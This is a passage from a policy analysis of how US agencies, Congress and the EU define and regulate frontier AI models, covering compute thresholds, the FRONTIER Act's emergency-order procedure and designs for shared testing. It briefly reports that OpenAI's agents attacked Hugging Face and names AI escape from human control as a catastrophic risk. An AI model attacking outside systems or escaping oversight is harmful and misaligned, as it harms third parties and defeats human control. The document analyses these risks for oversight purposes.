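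The one-way power protects small companies, which could plan around 10^26 without worrying that an official would lower the figure. A court could also easily decide whether a change was within the official's authority. This approach would suit a Congress that worries more about a regulator expanding its reach than about capable models trained with less computing power.

Changes would also be slow. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, and a new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the Under Secretary waited the full two years and then needed 18 months to write the rule, an increase would take effect about four years after the last review.

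### One route for restricting a model

The FRONTIER Act's definitions would apply "in this Act," so agencies would not have to agree on a definition. Treasury could keep its investment thresholds, and the NSA could keep its classified one. Congress would instead limit who can order a developer to stop.

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The procedure has four main steps:

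1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
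4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The same section makes this the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency or official, including the President, may limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to stop it.

Suppose the NSA's tests suggest that a new model could attack power grids. CISA wants the developer to cut off all users, while another agency wants to keep the model available to electricity companies so they can repair their software. Today each agency might look for authority in its own statutes and send its own instructions. Under section 8, both would have to persuade the Secretary, who could restrict the model for everyone except named utilities. The developer would receive one order, even if the three agencies had three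 definitions of a frontier model. A common definition could not guarantee a single order, because the agencies could still disagree about what to do with the model.

However, the Secretary has to consult only the Under Secretary, who works in the same department. The bill does not require the Secretary to ask the NSA or CISA for evidence, so a single decision-maker could act without knowing what the best-informed agency knows.

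The exclusive power also has limits. The most important is that an agency could try to avoid the hearing and the 90-day limit by giving a different reason for its action. For example, if Commerce had based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic in substantial part on an imminent catastrophic risk, section 8 would have made the letter unenforceable, because Commerce did not follow the procedure. If Commerce had based it on keeping a model from foreign military-intelligence services, section 8 might not have applied. A judge would have to decide what the agency's real reason was.

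The clause covers only imminent risks, so it would also not apply to an official who relied on a less urgent danger. This is odd because the official with the weaker case would have more room under other laws.

The clause protects only models above 10^26 operations, so agencies would keep whatever powers they have over a small distilled model. An emergency order against a large model extends to models later trained on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not bind an unrelated company that copied the model's abilities.

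Anthropic's draft would limit the government more. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and CNA reports that the draft prohibits any other agency or officer from suspending one. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these limits could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right if agencies already have the power to stop one, but no court has ruled on the June letter, which is the best test of that power.

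### Wording borrowed from the states

Much of the FRONTIER Act's model test comes from California's SB 53. The state law has the same three-part description of a foundation model, the same threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly the same sentence about later training, and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic risk. The number 10^26 and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" appeared before that in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which ceased to be in force about 18 months before the wording reached Congress.

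California counts a weapons risk only if the model gives "expert-level assistance," but the House drafters changed this to help that is "not publicly available" and added cyber weapons. They also introduced the problem with "substantial modification" when they copied California's sentence, which refers to "material modifications." The federal bill uses that term for changes to a company's safety framework.

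Other parts resemble laws in New York and Illinois. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's RAISE Act, whereas California allows 15 days in most cases. The annual compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois's SB 315. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

The company test is the main difference. California defines a large frontier developer by revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and the June federal draft used the same figure and period. A Utah bill also included thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it died in the state senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

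The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of the state law it borrowed from. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would override. The incident-reporting part of the ban extended beyond frontier models because it referred to incidents "involving an AI model," with no minimum size. A state might therefore have been unable to require reports from a developer at 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal bill would not have required them either.

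California has a gentler way to avoid duplication. SB 53 allows a developer to meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal one:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. The federal reports do not have to go to the state.
2. A developer declares that it intends to comply through the federal standard.
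3. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting the state's. Failing to meet it violates state law.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline might well qualify, since it is shorter than California's. But the arrangement would work smoothly only while the federal and state definitions matched. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 10^27, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer file federal reports and would have to go back to reporting to California. The clause covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to publish the safety frameworks California requires.

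### What Trahan's revision changed

The clearest change in Trahan's November version concerns these state laws. The bill would let more protective ones stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's account of her summary. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three leading bills would preempt stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. Neither account describes a change to the 10^26 threshold, the company tiers or the exclusive federal power.

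The revision would make California's clause on federal compliance more useful, because SB 53 would remain in force alongside the federal law. It would also prolong the differences between federal and state definitions. Under the July text, a developer could have largely ignored the states' definitions for the three preempted subjects. Under the revision, it would need to check its models against each stronger state law.

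Hashim and colleagues find the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. A limit on the rate of capability gains would require a definition with a starting point, an agreed measure of capability and a period over which to calculate growth, whereas a compute threshold identifies models that have passed a fixed level.

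### Arguments over scope

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act emphasize how few companies it would affect. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin calls it a targeted approach that focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier. That is a fair description of the top tier, but it fits the lowest tier less well because that tier has no revenue or spending minimum. Kumar and Manning forecast about 81 public models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Some developers may have several of these models, but the lowest tier would probably still include more than a handful of companies unless the Under Secretary raised the threshold.

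Some supporters want the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for leaving testing methods open to improvement, but also asked for tools that would push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

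The industry objects more to the duties than to the thresholds. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data sharing in the Great American AI Act could endanger trade secrets. A narrower test of which companies are covered would spare some firms this risk, but the largest developers would face it under any plausible definition.

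Preemption caused the deepest disagreement over the June draft, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter, argued that fifty different state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

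His standard is a useful check on the bills' definitions. The June draft's preemption covered AI model development in general, but its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act narrowed this mismatch by listing three subjects, and Trahan's revision removed most of the remaining mismatch.

Other proposals would require defining a more powerful kind of AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before they use powerful new models to build successors. For duties that apply before training, Congress would need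 to decide which models are covered using an estimate of training compute or a test based on the company.

### Prospects after the elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act never became a single bill. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its drafters split it up because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Several parts cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

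There is little time for that plan, since bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would push their own bill through the final session. One candidate was a reported proposal by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, though it appeared far from a deal.

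The November elections gave Democrats both chambers. Lau and colleagues count majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. President Trump could then veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Mandatory licensing would be especially hard to pass without his support, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down.

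The SAFE AI Act starts with one Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, and was the only bipartisan bill of the three when Hashim and colleagues compared them. Its supporters call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Most of its requirements would not take effect for 18 months, even if it passed quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier-model safety, but that divided government will make the scope and timing uncertain.

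Congress has its own coordination problem. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. If the committees on commerce, science, finance and defense each write their own AI bills, they could define frontier models differently, and agencies would have much less freedom to reconcile definitions in law than definitions they wrote themselves.

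## Should every agency use one definition, and how could it work?

Congress could pass one definition and order every agency to use it, which developers would find easier to follow. But a single definition would remove one advantage of the current mix, in which a dangerous model that one agency's test misses may still meet another's.

### The case for one definition

Sexton wants Congress to adopt a single national standard because companies offer the same frontier model across state and national borders. Maldonado warns that legal definitions may diverge further as the technology changes. Both write mostly about state and foreign laws, but their reasoning also applies to federal agencies.

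A common definition could close some gaps. If BIS and CISA used the same test, CISA would not overlook a model that BIS already treated as advanced. But a shared definition would not give any agency power to act. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) calls a subject over which no agency has authority an "underlap." American biology models are close to this, because no current federal program for advanced models requires their developers to do anything.

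A shared definition could also lower costs. Freeman and Rossi count inconsistent and duplicative rules among the main weaknesses of divided authority. They cite food safety, which involved fifteen federal agencies. In 2008, government auditors found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources" in that system. For AI, however, the savings from classifying a model once may be small. BIS expected its reporting rule to take each company about 333 hours a year, and most of that time would have gone into answering questions, which would take just as long under a shared definition.

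The argument from comparable data is stronger. Suppose Treasury learns of six serious incidents in a year among models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Commerce learns of two among models trained with more than 10^26. These figures don't show whether larger models are more prone to serious incidents, because the same incident may be in both totals and the groups contain different numbers of models. But the agencies could largely fix this without agreeing on a threshold. If both recorded each model's training compute the same way, Treasury could pick out its incidents above 10^26 and compare them with Commerce's. Commerce could not produce a total for models above 10^25 to compare with Treasury's, because it would have no reports on models below its own threshold.

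Agreeing on one definition would take a lot of work in any case. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's plan to build a federal framework out of voluntary commitments, state laws, CAISI's testing and the EU's code of practice. Khan points out that these share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so harmonizing them would be a substantial project in itself.

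### The case against

Agencies also have different aims. If every agency adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, Treasury would have to allow American investment in a Chinese developer with a model at 5 × 10^25, which it now prohibits. If every agency adopted 10^25 instead, an export control on model weights would cover dozens of ordinary commercial models. Supporters of a single definition can answer that agencies may attach different duties to the same category, as the SEC and CFTC do with swaps. That works when agencies are dividing up products between them, but less well when they disagree about how powerful a model must be to warrant regulation.

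When agencies' responsibilities overlap, one can also catch another's mistakes. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling regulator that fails to enforce its safety standards, while a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig finds the problem. Gersen compares duplicate agencies to the engines of a jumbo jet, because the plane can usually land after losing one. He adds that this protection depends on the agencies' errors being largely independent.

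Some invented figures show why. Suppose two agencies use different tests, and each misses 20 percent of dangerous models.

- If their errors are independent, both miss the same model only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).
- If they use the same test and make the same errors, both miss it 20 percent of the time.
- If each relaxes because the other is watching, and its own rate rises to 50 percent, both miss it 25 percent of the time. One careful agency would have done better.

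Together, the two agencies miss fewer models than the careful one as long as each misses less than about 45 percent. But they also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless models, together they will cover 19 percent.

The third case is a serious objection to relying on overlap. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which duplication helps when the agencies' aims differ greatly from those of Congress, because it moves policy closer to what Congress wants. When their aims are already close to those of Congress, each agency is tempted to leave the work to the other, and the results get worse. Commerce and the NSA may be less likely to do this than two similar offices, because they have different aims and have competed over testing, but this is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured it.

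Overlapping authority makes it harder for companies to influence or choose their regulator. A lobbyist has to persuade several agencies instead of one. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) argues that after the financial crisis Congress should have considered giving bank regulators more overlapping authority, so that a bank could not choose the weakest one. It also argues that how much agencies overlap and how closely they coordinate are separate choices. Agencies could therefore coordinate on AI while keeping their own definitions of frontier models.

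However, agencies that share a statute can interpret its terms differently. Gersen explains that courts have tended to respond by treating one agency as authoritative, which undoes part of the benefit Congress hoped to get from having several. Judges now interpret statutes for themselves, so two agencies that contradicted each other would probably both be less persuasive to them.

Finally, a wrong threshold does more damage when every agency uses it. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s failed for several years because the whole system of controls relied on one outdated measure. Errors in a single definition would be easier to find and fix, since more people would examine it and Congress or an agency could correct it in one place. But the correction would have to satisfy every agency that relied on the definition, and until it was made, none of them would have a second test to use.

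### Compute as a first filter

Agencies that want to share a test for frontier models have to choose what it measures. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for training compute, but only as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed the threshold would have to notify the government and evaluate those models. The evaluation results, rather than compute, would generally determine which safeguards a model needs. Officials could require some precautions based on compute alone, provided they could lift any that proved unnecessary.

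Their main reason is that officials can use compute as a measure early and check it with little effort. They calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full theoretical speed, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Officials could therefore check a developer's figure against a cloud company's records without learning how the model works. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers and that rules based on compute could be aligned with rules on computing hardware.

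Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in initial training. When they wrote, later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and developers repeated them so often that recounting would have been impractical. Yet they cite estimates that later improvements can improve a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. By those estimates, a model with 10^25 operations of initial training could perform like one with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

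This part of their proposal soon became outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that later stages account for 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for initial training, the total would be 9.4 × 10^25 with a 10 percent share for later stages and 1.06 × 10^26 with a 20 percent share. Only the second total exceeds 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count failed runs that a developer restarts, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release.

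A broader criticism is that the compute filter can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly well below 10^26 operations. If the filter misses such a model, the model also won't get the tests that would have revealed its abilities.

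According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), while developers improved models mainly through larger initial training runs, officials could see who was acquiring scarce chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do. Officials lose some of this foresight as developers find other ways to improve models. Heim and Koessler anticipated this problem and recommended adding other measures as compute became a poorer guide. The 2025 paper therefore weakens the case for relying on compute alone more than the case for starting with compute and adding other measures.

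### Capability tests and developer-based tests

Maldonado and Sexton both prefer definitions based on capability, which would cover a small model that could break into computer systems but not a large one that couldn't. Maldonado would have Congress direct CAISI to write such a definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Khan adds that there are no agreed ways to measure cyber or biological capabilities, let alone a model's tendency to escape human control. Government testing partly addresses the first objection, because a developer cannot avoid the NSA's tests by neglecting its own, although under a voluntary framework it can decline to hand over the model. Officials also need a way to choose which models to test, and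 compute is the easiest criterion to apply.

A developer-based test avoids most of these measurements. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the list of leading models. They compare AI companies to banks, whose safety depends on their daily operations, rather than to drug makers, whose regulators approve one product at a time.

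They also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method. A company might own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. Agencies would miss these dangers if a rule had them examine each model separately.

The test has an obvious weakness: it would miss a capable model from a small company. In the five-model example, a $1 billion test would cover the distilled cyber model if a large laboratory had trained it, but not if a start-up had. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems out of their proposal, so a specialized biology model might also fall outside the test. The test would also work poorly for some agencies. For example, an American investor may be unable to find out how much a private Chinese company spends on AI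 research.

The 2026 FRONTIER Act uses both approaches, with a compute threshold for basic duties and tests of revenue and spending for heavier ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a similar mix, in which a company falls under the law because of a model it developed, and the duties apply to the whole company. For federal agencies, compute seems most useful for deciding which models to examine, capability tests for decisions about access and release, and a developer-based test for duties such as security and audits.

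### How the EU combines a number with judgment

The European Union's AI Act already combines compute with capability. It imposes extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains how a model enters that category:

- **Presumption.** A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body.
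- **Designation.** The Commission can add a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Developers that stay in the category must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

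The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without new legislation. Under an explanatory passage in the act, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data count toward the threshold. American agencies have left the treatment of synthetic data unclear.

A developer can calculate before training whether the presumption will apply, and the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But the Commission needs enough staff to handle disputes. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers contested a third of them, the Commission would have 55 cases to decide. It also can't designate a model unless somebody notices it.

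The presumption would not apply to the distilled cyber model if only its own training, at 3 × 10^24 operations, counted, but the Commission could still designate it. The Commission might be unable to designate the biology model, because the category includes only general-purpose models.

In the United States, no single agency has the Commission's role. Congress would have to create one or divide the work among existing agencies.

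### Three designs

There are at least three ways to divide it. The table separates what named sources propose from what follows only by analogy with other fields.

| Design | What the agencies share | What each agency decides | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definition for all | The test, the number and the exemptions | The duties it attaches | Sexton and Maldonado propose versions, with a role for CAISI |
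| Common measurements | Counting rules, test results and one record for each model | Its own threshold, exemptions and duties | Inferred from the pathogen lists, the export test for "specially designed" parts and the joint car standards |
| One agency's designation | The decision that a model is covered | The duties it attaches | Inferred from the State Department's power to decide which export list applies |

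The White House has started work on defining a different term, "super intelligence." Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, tells agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence." Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the two terms mean the same thing for now. The President's science and technology adviser had until late November to send him a proposed statutory definition and proposed changes to other laws that use the older term. The order does not say whether the White House will publish the proposal, and only Congress could enact it. A definition that simply replaced the existing one for AI would not change the agencies' thresholds. One limited to the most advanced systems could become the first design, but it would disrupt every law that now relies on the broad definition.

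Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director already designates covered frontier models, which is half of the third design. The order does not require Commerce or Treasury to apply the designation to their own rules. If other agencies had to follow the designation, they would be enforcing a decision whose reasons they could not publish.

### The second design, agency by agency

Under the second design, Commerce, Treasury, the NSA and CISA would measure models once, and each agency would then apply its own thresholds. The White House text of Executive Order 14409 already requires Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop the classified tests together. The arrangement below is inferred from precedent except where a source is named, and its numbers are illustrative.

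| Agency | What it would contribute | What it would decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI counts training compute, keeps the records and runs biology tests | BIS decides which models or weights need an export license |
| Treasury | Information about Chinese developers from investors' notices | Which investments to prohibit |
| NSA | Classified cyber tests | Which models are covered frontier models |
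| CISA | Reports of attacks in which someone used an AI model | When to warn hospitals, utilities and other operators |

CAISI would open a record for a model if its training passed any of these limits:

- 10^25 operations in total;
- 10^23 operations, if the training data were mostly biological sequences;
- 10^24 operations of further training, if the model learned from or built on another model above 10^25.

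These limits follow Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter. Passing one would lead to measurement and testing but would not by itself restrict the model. A new model would then go through five steps:

1. Before training, the developer sends CAISI an estimate of the compute it will use.
2. After training, it reports separate figures for initial training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, failed runs and any larger model it learned from. CAISI checks them against the computing provider's records.
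3. The NSA tests the model's cyber skills and CAISI tests its biological skills, within the 30 days of early access that developers already offer for covered frontier models.
4. Each agency adds up the figures that its own rule counts, applies its threshold and enters the result in the record.
5. CAISI sends the developer one notice that lists every agency's decision.

Separate figures would let agencies keep disagreeing about what counts. For the distilled cyber model, the record would list 3 × 10^24 operations for its own training and 5 × 10^26 for the larger model. Treasury would add the two figures, BIS could ignore the second, and the NSA would look mainly at the test results. Agencies would still need to answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about failed runs and synthetic data, but one agency could change its answer without making developers recount everything.

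Participation would be voluntary unless Congress required it. Chinese developers would probably refuse, in which case CAISI would have to estimate their figures from public information and its own tests of publicly available models.

#### Who breaks ties

Each agency would apply its own threshold, so agencies could reach different decisions about the same model without anyone having to settle the difference. If they disagreed about a measurement, or if two of their duties conflicted, someone would need to decide. OMB could do this, much as the Financial Stability Oversight Council can settle disputes over the joint swap rules. OMB might have 15 days to decide, and the higher measurement would apply until it did.

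Gersen cautions that any central referee depends on information from the agencies, and each agency has an interest in presenting information that favors its own position. OMB should therefore see the developer's figures and the test results as well as the agencies' summaries.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is another candidate. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy and issue a report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. But one of its leaders is the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Commerce might doubt that he would be neutral in a dispute with the NSA.

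#### When the numbers change

CAISI could review the counting rules every six months, and the agencies could all review their thresholds on the same date each year. Heim and Koessler cite more efficient training as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one are evidence that the covered models pose little risk and a growing number of small companies above the threshold.

A yearly review would not always lead to a change that year. Khan notes that an agency revising binding requirements has to seek comments and justify each change, which also gives it some protection from pressure by the companies it regulates. The departments that list dangerous pathogens must review their lists every two years, but one review took about four years. An emergency procedure like the CDC's, which takes comments after the rule is in effect, would help agencies respond to a sudden discovery.

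#### How to share classified results

The NSA could reduce its test results to three levels, such as low, elevated and high. Cleared officials at all four agencies would see the full results. Each developer would receive its own model's level and an unclassified summary of the reasons.

Treasury could not prohibit an investment based on these levels, because investors apply its rule themselves and the levels would be secret. It could still use the levels to judge whether its published thresholds fail to cover dangerous models.

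Sharing even this much would take preparation. Khan writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use intelligence in model testing do not exist in usable form. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also raises the problem of who learns the evaluation results. Three levels would solve that problem for developers but not for the public.

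The tests could also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose tests they were checking than of the developers.

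### Testing the designs on two difficult models

The distilled cyber model and the biology model are the hardest cases among the five invented models, because both have dangerous skills but neither used close to 10^26 operations in its own training. The table assumes both developers are American and cooperate with the government. Its first two rows are versions of a single definition.

| Design | Distilled cyber model, 3 × 10^24 | Biology model, 2 × 10^24 |
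|---|---|---|
| One definition: 10^26 operations of the model's own training | Every agency misses it | Every agency misses it |
| One definition: dangerous capabilities | All agencies cover it, if somebody tests it | All agencies cover it, if the definition includes biology and somebody tests it |
| Common measurements | Gets a record because it learned from a larger model; the NSA tests it and probably covers it | Gets a record at 10^23; CAISI tests it, but none of the four agencies has a program that requires action |
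| NSA designation that others must recognize | All agencies cover it, if the NSA tests it | All agencies miss it, unless it also has cyber skills |

A single compute threshold does worst. Its drafters could fix it by counting the compute used to train the larger model and by adding a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but only if they foresaw each problem. A capability definition could cover both models and is the best version of the first design, but it still needs a way to find models worth testing. If CAISI tested only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would test neither of these.

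The third design handles the cyber model quickly and gives the developer one clear answer, but other agencies would repeat any mistake the NSA made. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring them to cover every model the NSA designates while allowing them to cover others as well. That would preserve some of the insurance that Gersen describes but lead to more false alarms.

The second design identifies both models, but no agency could require safeguards if CAISI concluded that the biology model could help somebody make a dangerous virus. Congress would have to make an agency responsible for requiring them. The President could take a weaker step by extending the voluntary early-access framework to cover biological as well as cyber capabilities.

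It would also be the most expensive design to run. Developers would still face several thresholds, and CAISI would need enough staff to keep up with every release. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish testing in time.

Some models would also fall below all three limits for opening a record. A model trained on DNA sequences with 8 × 10^22 operations would not get a record, however useful it was to someone making a weapon. Under a remedy modeled on the EU's scientific panel, any of the four agencies, or a group of outside scientists, could ask CAISI to open a record for a model below the limits, giving reasons for the request.
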